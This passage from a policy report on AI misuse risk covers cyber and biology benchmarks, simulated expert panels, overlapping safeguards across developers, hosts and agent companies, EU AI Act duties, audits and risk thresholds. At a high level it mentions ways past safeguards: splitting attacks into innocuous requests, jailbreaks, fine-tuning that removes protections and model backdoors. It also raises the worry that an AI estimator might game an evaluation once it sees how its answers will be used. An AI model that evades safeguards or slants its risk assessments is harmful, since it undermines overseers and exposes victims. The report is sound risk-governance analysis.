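| BountyBench | 40 real flaws for which companies paid rewards | At most 5 tasks solved at the first attempt | Murray and colleagues used it | Moderate: covers one phase of an attack |
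| CyberGym | 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws | About 20% | A single public study | High for exploiting flaws |
| 32-step network attack | A simulated corporate network | 22 steps on average; 6 full completions in 10 attempts | Repeated by the AI Security Institute, but not by anyone else | High: covers a chain of linked steps |

They chose the network attack as their main indicator and BountyBench as a secondary one. They kept CyberGym as a candidate and excluded Cybench because it was saturated.

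Some of these verdicts were already doubtful in July. The 20% for CyberGym comes from the 2025 study that introduced the benchmark. The BountyBench result appears to be the 12.5% that Murray and colleagues report for an OpenAI coding agent running o3, also from 2025. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of CyberGym in OpenAI's own version of the test. Anterola and colleagues reasonably refuse to use that figure as an indicator because nobody outside OpenAI has checked it, but the figure makes it hard to believe that the best 2026 models would still score only 20% on the full set.

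GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the assessment was complete. Until someone publishes results for current models, the safest reading is that BountyBench and CyberGym were unsaturated in 2025 but may be saturated now. Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench tasks, and less than 18 months later the best score was about 93%.

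### Asking experts what a score means

A company with a good indicator still needs to know how the chance of entry changes with the score. Murray and colleagues put this question to experts. Few people know what 60% on Cybench would mean for a criminal, so the researchers asked about specific tasks instead of percentages, choosing about five of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked what the parameter would be if this were the hardest task that the criminals' AI could solve more than nine times in ten. They also encouraged the experts to consider what else such an AI could probably do, not just the skills the task tests.

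The experts' answers give a few points, and the analyst fills in the values between them. For example, experts might put the ransomware group's chance of entry at 32% if the AI can solve the third task and 38% if it can solve the fourth. A new model that falls halfway between the two would get 35%. With the other steps at 50% each, the chance of success would be 8.75%, and expected harm would rise from $240 million to about $263 million a year. The method's main advantage is that the company can repeat this calculation for every new model without asking the experts again.

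The method needs a ranking of tasks by difficulty. Cybench provides one by recording how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. BountyBench has no such ranking, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and had an expert check a subset. AI models don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty, so a model that solves a hard task but fails an easier one has no exact place on the scale.

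The nine-in-ten rule can also hide a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview solved the simulated network attack only 6 times in 10, so under that rule it counts as unable to solve it. But the difference between 6 and 9 successes in 10 would matter little to a criminal who can try again.

A bigger problem is that some parameters have no suitable benchmark. Murray and colleagues generally used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in real software. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so some of their least relevant evidence is for phishing by amateurs, which had the largest increase in harm of their nine scenarios.

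The middle level of AI assistance, the best AI of autumn 2025, combines the Cybench score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the BountyBench score of OpenAI's coding agent, so it doesn't describe a real product either. The highest level assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and models have now almost reached that point on Cybench. Any parameter that depends on Cybench would therefore get nearly the same estimate for a much stronger model next year as for one from this summer.

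Each of the nine experts on the panel had to make up to 50 estimates, for ten parameters at five levels of ability, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. One scenario could take an expert up to a month of part-time work, even though the researchers shortened the process by skipping any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

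One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks linked to a parameter. In a group of nine, one odd answer can move the average considerably. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert should usually give a wider range when their answer is far from the others', and Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.08, or almost none, to 0.8.

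### Replacing the experts with a language model

Nine such panels would have been slow and expensive, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts in eight of the nine scenarios. It used five invented profiles, including a specialist who attacks companies' networks to test their defences. For each profile, the model analysed the benchmark task, then gave an estimate with reasons. It did only one round of estimates, because a second had made little difference in earlier trials.

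Ransomware against small firms was the only scenario with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The two groups disagreed mainly over quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, which the simulated experts put much lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps only because all five were profiles of the same model and so not independent.

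Some of the simulated answers were inconsistent. The model sometimes predicted that an AI that could solve a harder task would help criminals less, even though the instructions said that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' ranges for total harm had longer tails at higher levels of AI ability, as one would expect for systems nobody had seen yet, but the simulated experts' ranges did not.

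Murray and colleagues found, encouragingly, that the simulated experts responded sensibly when the researchers made the attackers more skilled or the defences stronger, and gave similar answers whether they saw scores from Cybench or BountyBench. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. In another comparison, the model's estimates followed those of one group of human experts but not those of a second group. Because the two groups disagreed, the match with one of them is only weak evidence that the model's estimates are accurate.

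The human estimates for small-firm ransomware can't validate the simulated experts' estimates for the other eight scenarios, because the simulated experts' error depends on what they are estimating. Their figures may be close to a human panel's where AI mainly raises the chance of success, but far too low where it mainly attracts more criminals. The attackers also range from amateurs to intelligence agencies, and there is much less public information about the agencies for a language model to learn from. The human panel could also be wrong, and the simulated experts may be right to doubt that solving hacking puzzles would help criminals much in practice.

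Jackson and colleagues object that this method uses AI to judge how dangerous AI is. The estimator may have the same blind spots as the model under assessment, and a more capable estimator might recognise how its answers will be used. They don't reject simulated experts, since human experts are so scarce, but they want human oversight and more validation.

For a partial check, humans could estimate only the number of groups, the attempts per group and the harm per success in each of the other eight scenarios. At five levels of ability, this would take 15 estimates per scenario instead of about 50, and it would cover the parameters on which the simulated experts did worst.

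### Biology, where there is nothing to calibrate against

A wrong estimate for ransomware will eventually conflict with police or insurance data, but almost no such data exists for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues describe the rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times as effectively zero, and the few attacks on record differ greatly. Analysts therefore can't observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success. They have to estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed at a step that hardly anyone has tried.

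The available tests also cover the steps of an attack unevenly. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning through obtaining and preparing the material to releasing it and avoiding detection. Models already do so well on written questions about planning that the main test can no longer measure improvement. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical knowledge of laboratory work, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. No test specifically covers release. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole chain, but outsiders can't repeat them.

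In those trials, Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of participants' written protocols by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Testers then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the later fall could both be due to chance. Here too, the scores are not risk estimates, because a person whose protocol scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed in a laboratory.

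A randomised trial can measure laboratory success directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI did, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

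AI may still have helped. The percentages represent only four or five completions in each group, so chance could easily hide a real effect. If the true completion rate without AI is 6.6%, a rough calculation suggests that a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss a doubling of that rate about three times in four.

A secondary analysis pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. An analyst should use the whole interval in a risk model rather than a factor of 1, which would assume that AI has no effect.

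The trial is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show what later models can do, since they may give better advice on the problems that stopped these participants. It also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who would need different help. As of early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

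When an attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, doubling any one of them doubles the total, however small the others are. Anterola and colleagues are therefore only partly right that large gains in planning may not change the overall risk much. They reason that language models mostly help with information, while several stages depend on materials and hands-on skill. But better planning makes little difference only if planning would nearly always have succeeded anyway. For example, improving a stage that already works 80% of the time can raise the total by at most a quarter. The total may still be tiny after doubling, but whether a tiny chance is acceptable depends on how many people would die, so their conclusion depends on baseline figures that nobody has.

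They also warn that the physical barriers may not last, because automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are making some of that work easier.

Anterola and colleagues decline to set a numerical threshold for biology because of these gaps. The three companies describe the lower level of biological risk in fairly similar words. The main obstacle is the lack of an indicator that is unsaturated, independently validated and covers the whole chain, and of expert estimates of what AI adds at each stage. RAND's 2024 study compared teams with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were, but it judged whole plans rather than stages. The cyber panel estimated each step, but for a different kind of attack. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU, with SaferAI responsible for the risk models.

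Another approach starts with a hypothetical experimental result. Murray and colleagues describe an example by Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, and Halstead, who suppose that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Righetti and Halstead then estimate how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. The number of people who would try is still a guess, but a company could use the method to work out before a trial which results should change its decision.

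### Which study for which parameter

No single kind of study can fill in a whole risk model, and the cheapest ones leave the most to judgement.

| Kind of study | What it can estimate | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether a model has an ability needed for one step | Low: automated, and reusable for each new model | Experts have to turn the score into a probability |
| Simulated network | Success over several linked steps | Moderate: a realistic network, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Depends on the defences and starting point that the testers chose |
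| Red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave | The chance that a criminal gets past the safeguards | High: skilled people, again for each model | Real criminals may find methods that the specialists missed |
| Uplift trial | The change in a person's chance of success at a step | Very high: for a laboratory trial, perhaps 150 people and several months | Out of date within about a year; impossible for some attackers |
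| Expert panel | Any parameter, including the number of groups and the harm per success | High: up to a month of part-time work per expert for one scenario | Experts disagree, most of all about quantities |
| Simulated experts | The same parameters as a panel | Low | Little validation, and apparently too low on quantities |
| Incident data | Past attempts and the harm per success | Low if the data exists | Rarely shows whether the attackers used AI |

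For the ransomware record, the agent company could use a benchmark such as BountyBench to estimate the chance of entry and a simulated network to estimate the chance of completing the later steps. It could reserve red-teaming for its own identity checks and tool limits, which nobody else will test. An uplift trial would make sense only if the result could change the decision and the company expected to sell much the same product for a year or more.

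None of these tests would show how many more criminals would take up ransomware because the product exists. Once the company has a reasonable estimate of what its agent can do, it would probably learn more by paying for better data on criminal groups than by running another benchmark.

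## Combining estimates across companies

Adding up different companies' estimates can count the same harm more than once. Like the agent company, the model's developer and its host (the cloud company whose servers run the model) may estimate how much harm criminals could do with the model. If each of the three puts the increase in expected harm at $140 million a year, the figure from the invented ransomware example, a regulator who adds the estimates gets $420 million. But expected harm is only $140 million a year higher than it would be without AI, because all three companies have counted the same attacks.

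Competing products cause a similar error. If ten agent companies each assume that all the criminal groups use their product, their estimates add up to $1.4 billion and count every group ten times. Dividing by ten gives the right total but is a poor guide to any one company's share, because a single product may attract most of the groups. The companies would have to agree on how many groups exist and then estimate how many use each product.

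### When two safeguards share a weakness

Suppose that the host and the agent company both look for misuse. The host misses 40% of the criminal groups and the agent company misses 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a group goes back to working without AI if either company catches it, and gets the product's full help if both miss it. The share of groups that gets through is then:

P(both miss) = P(host misses) × P(agent company misses, given that the host misses)

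If the two companies' misses are independent, the agent company misses half of the groups that get past the host, so 20% of groups get past both and $28 million of the $140 million remains. If the agent company misses every group that the host misses, 40% get past both and $56 million remains. Under an assumed limit of $50 million a year, the product passes in the first case and fails in the second, although each company's miss rate is the same in both.

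| Share of the host's misses that the agent company also misses | Share of groups that gets past both | Remaining harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 50% (independent) | 20% | $28m |
| 75% | 30% | $42m |
| About 89% | About 36% | $50m |
| 100% | 40% | $56m |

The misses could overlap if both companies bought the same filter or built their own filters on the same language model. They could also overlap if both companies judge one request at a time, because a group that splits its attack into harmless-looking requests would get past both. But the overlap could also be smaller than chance would suggest. If the host examines the text of requests while the agent company checks identities and payments, each may catch groups that the other would miss.

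The companies could easily exaggerate what their safeguards achieve. The host would report that it prevents $84 million of harm, or 60% of the $140 million increase, and the agent company would report $70 million. These figures add up to $154 million, more than the whole increase. If the misses are independent, the two companies together prevent $112 million, because $42 million of the harm comes from groups that either company would have caught on its own. If the agent company misses everything that the host misses, the total is only $84 million, and the agent company's monitoring adds nothing to the host's.

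To measure the overlap, testers have to run the same test cases against both safeguards. Suppose they open 200 accounts that behave like criminal groups, and the host misses 80 while the agent company misses 100. The testers then have to compare the two lists to find how many accounts both companies missed. If both missed the same 60, 30% got through and $42 million remains.

Even then, 200 accounts are slightly too few for a decision, because the 95% interval for the share that gets through runs from about 24% to 36%, or $33 million to $51 million, which includes the limit. With 1,000 accounts and the same result, it would run from $38 million to $46 million. These intervals cover only sampling error. They don't include the uncertainty in the $140 million, or the difference between test accounts and real criminals, who can keep trying new methods and so probably get through more often.

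### One fault in thousands of products

Companies that don't know each other can also be exposed to the same fault. Suppose that 1,000 products use the same model, and that each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten products fail in a typical year, and 30 or more almost never do. If all the failures come from one fault in the model, no products fail in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 fail at a total cost of $1 billion.

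Each company estimates a 1% chance of losing $1 million in both cases, so a regulator could add all 1,000 estimates correctly and still not know whether to expect small, steady losses or a rare disaster.

This has happened with ordinary software. Plexal and GCSCC recount how, in 2020, attackers put malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, whose software many governments and corporations use, and gained access to thousands of networks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to check whether correlated failures across high-stakes uses could make a model's effects catastrophic.

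AI agents can cause harm across companies even when none of them malfunctions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that agents built on similar models and overlapping data may settle on the same strategy without any agreement between the firms that use them. In financial markets, they could all sell at once. The paper notes that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial sector by the end of 2026.

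A stress test could work for the ransomware example too. The developer would ask what happens if a new jailbreak defeats its model's refusals in every agent product on the same day. The agent company can't run this test because it doesn't know who else uses the model. The developer may not know either, if some of its customers buy access through a host.

### What each company has to pass on

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a company at the end of the chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, the supplier may not know that it created the risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. Better disclosure can directly solve only the first problem, but it also gives the companies a chance to find the interactions through joint tests.

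For the ransomware record, they would need to exchange at least the following:

| Information | Who provides it, and to whom | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Developer to agent company | Model version, tools, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on |
| Known limits | Developer and host to agent company | Kinds of request that get past refusals or filters; abilities that nobody has tested |
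| Miss rates | Host and agent company to whoever combines the estimates | Which test accounts each one missed |
| Changes | Each company to the others | New model versions, filters, tools or terms of access, before they take effect |
| Incidents | Agent company to host and developer | Accounts closed for suspected ransomware, and how the group got past the checks |

A miss rate is hard to interpret without its test conditions. The host may miss 40% of groups that ask openly for ransomware but 80% of those that disguise their requests. Changes to either company's safeguards also matter, because they can alter how many groups both companies miss even when neither miss rate changes. If the agent company replaces its filter with the host's, it might still miss 50% of groups, but these would now be largely the same groups that the host misses.

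Incident reports go the other way along the chain, from agent companies to the developer. An agent company may see only one odd account, but the developer could notice that 30 agent companies have reported the same trick. But companies have a reason not to look for incidents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that careful monitoring creates evidence that a regulator can use against the company, while a company with minimal monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance. A rule that punishes every reported miss would therefore lead to fewer reports. It would be better to penalise companies for failing to test or report, and to treat an honestly reported miss more leniently.

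Information can also fail to reach a company when an intermediary stands between it and the model's developer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. A company that builds a product on Copilot deals with Microsoft, but a firm in Microsoft's position may not have full information about the model it bought. The same problem arises when a company rents a model through a cloud service, since its contract is with the cloud company and it may have none with the developer.

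### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials also lists models, datasets and often the filters and tools around them. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, have fields for models and datasets.

These inventories are most useful when somebody finds a fault. If a model version turns out to contain a backdoor, a company with an up-to-date inventory can look up which of its products use that version instead of asking every team. An inventory can also reveal early that two safeguards share a weakness. If the host and the agent company both list the same filter, nobody should assume that their misses are independent.

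But an inventory doesn't show how well a component works. It can list the filter and the model but leave out the filter's miss rate and the conditions under which the model was tested. It also doesn't show how components behave together. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made up of four AI agents, for data analysis, trading analysis, carrying out trades and evaluating risk. An inventory could list all four agents and their models, but the adviser might still make a bad trade because one agent misread another's output.

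Some components aren't known in advance. An agent may choose a web service while it is working, and Schnurr notes that the service's owner may never learn that its data went into a high-risk system. A supplier may also update a hosted model under the same name, so the customer's inventory looks unchanged. The agent product would need a log of the services and model versions each task used, in addition to a list made at release.

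### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for a listed area such as education or the administration of justice. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, but a later company can take over that role.

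| Rule | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models document them for the authorities and inform companies that build on them | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | The same dates |
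| Article 25 | Suppliers to providers of high-risk systems agree in writing what information and help they will give; original providers assist companies that turn their systems into high-risk ones | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. The later dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

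Article 53 entitles regulators to more information than customers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, a developer must show the EU's AI Office the results of the model's evaluation on request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a separate duty to inform companies that build on the model. The minimum contents of that information, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, include a general description of the model but not evaluation results or miss rates. The agent company is entitled to enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but a developer could argue that a few paragraphs are enough. The information will also be generic. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a developer has to document known bias in its training data but doesn't have to predict how the risks to a bank in Frankfurt differ from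 those to a bank in London.

Article 25 comes closer to what the companies in the example need. Under the text as amended in July, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

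The article probably wouldn't help with the ransomware group, because its duties depend on the product's intended use, and no provider intends its product for ransomware. The agent company could still come under the high-risk rules if its customers can use the product in schools, for example. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its documents and contracts. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

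CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) describes hosts, such as cloud and model platforms, as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates". Yet in the example, the host catches a larger share of misuse than the agent company does.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify how much a company can change a general-purpose model before it becomes responsible for the result. The Commission's guidelines set a test based on computing power, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, that is more than 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Even then, the modifier's duties, such as documenting new data, cover only the modification, according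 to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

The test is easy to apply but measures the wrong thing for this purpose. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, so a company could make a model far more dangerous without approaching the limit. A company could also exceed the limit without making a model more dangerous, for example by teaching it Finnish. Williams and colleagues reported in March 2025, before the guidelines came out, that the AI Office expected very few modifiers to count as providers. A high limit has the benefit of sparing thousands of small firms paperwork, but a better test would also check whether refusal rates or dangerous abilities had changed.

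The Act provides for common methods of measurement, though mainly for other quantities. Article 53, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission specify how developers should calculate parts of their documentation, in particular training compute and the model's energy consumption, so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. Nothing in Articles 25, 53 or 55 requires a host and an agent company to compare what their safeguards miss. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds more detailed duties, including risk tiers, but it is for the developers of those models.

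In June 2026 the AI Office was still working on guidelines about responsibilities along the value chain and about substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. A complaint could help the agent company get documents that the developer owes it, but not a miss rate, because nobody is required to measure one.

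### Who should be responsible

A company that controls a risk may not know about it, which is a problem for the rule that whoever controls a risk should be responsible for it. The host and the agent company can close accounts, and the developer can retrain the model. The agent company could also switch off its product's ability to run code, but it may not know that the model's refusals fail when a request involves code. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both knowledge and control at the same time.

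Responsibility could instead depend on what each company knows. The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues says organisations should take on the risk management tasks for which they have enough information or ability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. This suits the developer, which knows most about its model. But a rule based on knowledge alone would reward companies for not testing, because they would know less and so be responsible for less. The profile partly avoids this by including organisations that have the opportunity to develop the ability.

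A third option is to divide responsibility by contribution to the risk, but contributions are hard to calculate because they depend on which safeguard is counted first. Assuming the two monitoring systems' misses are independent, the host's monitoring prevents $84 million if it comes first, and the agent company's then prevents another $28 million. If the agent company's monitoring comes first, it prevents $70 million and the host's prevents another $42 million. The total is $112 million either way. Averaging the two orders would credit the host with $63 million and the agent company with $49 million, but averaging is a convention, and neither company could check the result without the other's data.

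Finally, the law could hold the last company in the chain responsible for everything. Victims and regulators would know whom to approach, and that company would have a strong reason to demand information from its suppliers, though it may have no power to make them provide it. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software companies in the United States have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who had little practical control. It also argues that developers can fix some problems, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, more reliably than their customers can. Williams and colleagues similarly expect that some rules for the original developers will be necessary, along with direct rules for modifiers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

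None of the four rules works well for every task, so it makes sense to assign tasks separately. In the ransomware example, each company would run and test the safeguards it controls and would have to disclose what it knows about their failures. The agent company would be responsible for the combined estimate because it chooses the tools and customers, but it would not be to blame for errors caused by a supplier's false or missing data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* takes a similar position on regulated firms such as banks, which would remain primarily responsible, but the law would consider what their suppliers contributed, knew and could have prevented.

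### Secrecy, bargaining power and auditors

Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. Criminals could use a list of the test accounts that a filter missed, and competitors could use a description of how the filter works. Schnurr warns that if the duty to share is vague or excessive, suppliers may refuse to sell to companies that build high-risk systems, including medical ones. This warning is plausible, although the project behind the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter duties. An overall miss rate reveals much less than a list of misses, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold it.

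The overlap is harder to publish safely because someone has to see both lists. An independent tester could open the same accounts with both companies, collect the results and publish only the share that got past both. Neither the host nor the agent company would see the other's list.

But a small agent company can't force a large host to take part. It could threaten to leave, though leaving helps only if another supplier discloses more. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% said their organisation had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance, but that is only five of 18 people. Article 25 allows the AI Office to recommend model contract terms, which would save small companies the cost of drafting their own. The terms would be voluntary, so a supplier with many other customers could still refuse them.

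Auditors could get further because they can inspect records that a supplier would never show a customer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the leading developers to interview staff and have secure access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. A few members of the audit team would examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. Several of the authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal too.

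Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out serious deception by it at the highest. The researchers consider the first level the best that current practice achieves and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

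For the ransomware calculation, auditors would need the raw results for each test account, the versions of both filters and the model, and the logs showing which accounts each company closed and why. They should choose the test accounts themselves, because a company could pick the ones it knows it can catch. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The measured overlap should therefore lapse as soon as either company changes its filter.

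Under their proposal, each audit covers one company, which is broader than testing a single model but not broad enough for this problem. One auditor could correctly report that the host misses 40%, and another that the agent company misses 50%, and nobody would know whether $28 million or $56 million remained. Audits under a state law, such as Illinois's SB 315, would leave the same gap unless the auditors could test both companies with the same accounts and compare the results.

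## Choosing where to set the threshold

A company can't decide whether to release a product from a risk estimate alone. In the ransomware example, the agent product had to stay within a limit of $50 million of extra harm a year, but that limit was assumed, not calculated. Analysts can use evidence to argue about whether the remaining harm is $42 million or $56 million, but whether $42 million is too much depends on what people get in return and who loses the money.

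Two people could accept the $42 million figure and still disagree about whether to release the product. One might argue that it saves its customers ten times as much in working time. The other might reply that most of the victims aren't customers, so they bear the risk without the savings. More data wouldn't settle this disagreement, or how cautious to be when the estimate is uncertain. A strict limit will sometimes block a harmless product and a loose one will sometimes let a dangerous product through, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make such choices, but for now companies make them, usually without saying so.

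### How other industries set limits

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to make these choices for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected some of the results:

| Activity | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in 1 billion | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year |
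| UK transport of dangerous substances | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000; acceptable at 1 in 1 million | An accident that kills 1,000 people, per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | The same |

A threshold's unit matters as much as its number. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, the aviation limit would allow one such failure every 20 years on average. If an AI company applied the same number to each conversation, and its chatbot held a billion conversations a day, the company would be accepting an average of one disaster a day.

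The number of hazards that one limit covers also matters. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three rocket launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which barely changed the total. An AI company that split cyber risk into nine scenarios and applied the full limit to each would in effect raise its total limit ninefold.

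Between the two UK nuclear limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If the agent company had an upper limit of $50 million and a lower limit of $5 million, it couldn't stop at $42 million. It would have to add an identity check that cost $1 million a year and prevented $10 million of harm, but not a human review of every task that cost $200 million and prevented $4 million. A measure that cost $8 million and prevented $4 million would be harder to judge. Critics call the principle vague and say it makes companies too cautious and holds back innovation. Its advantage over a single limit is that a company just below the limit still has to improve.

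Most regulators seem to have copied these limits from other industries or countries, and few calculated them. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year, but limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary by a factor of 100,000. Some regulators looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and US nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal. Maritime regulators tried to calculate a limit by taking aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying it to shipping. For AI, revenue would miss benefits such as scientific advances, and it wouldn't show whether the people at risk share in the benefits.

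These industries can also measure things that AI developers can't. Engineers show that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion limit by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how the failures combine. Relying on crash counts instead would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure to be 95% sure. The calculation is possible because engineers know how the parts connect, and the parts don't behave differently when inspected. AI developers have few past incidents to learn from, don't understand well why their models fail, and face attackers who adapt. They know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Developers can therefore borrow the structure of these limits, such as a stated unit and a middle zone, more safely than the numbers.

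### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform release decisions and capability thresholds, but not to determine either. They cite a precedent from the US nuclear industry, where regulators use safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements. A company whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, but it wouldn't automatically have to cancel the release.

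The best argument for applying risk thresholds directly is that a capability threshold already depends on a judgement about risk, but doesn't state the number. A model's score can stay the same while the risk changes. If the number of ransomware groups doubled, the agent product would do about twice as much harm with the same score. If small firms all improved their backups, a threshold that used to be sensible might become too strict. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for different dangers, so a company can see whether it is spending its safety budget on the smaller one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever estimate it got is acceptable.

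One argument for relying on capability thresholds alone is that risk estimates are imprecise and hard to check. Murray and colleagues' 90% range for ransomware against small firms includes both $50 million and $500 million a year, so we can't tell from it whether a product exceeds a limit set at either figure. A company that wants to release the product can also choose assumptions that give a low estimate. Expert guesses are much harder for outsiders to check than capability tests, which they can rerun.

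Capability thresholds also give engineers a deadline. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a retrospective by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes one of the original goals as pushing companies to work urgently on safeguards. If a company has announced that a capability is unsafe without certain protections, it has a reason to build them before its models gain that capability.

However, capability thresholds still involve guesswork, because somebody has to judge whether an ability is dangerous, and that judgement is as uncertain as any risk estimate. The advantage is that a company can make the judgement before it has a finished model waiting for release. This is probably the best reason to use risk estimates mainly for setting capability thresholds, but it applies only if the company can't move the threshold when a model is about to cross it.

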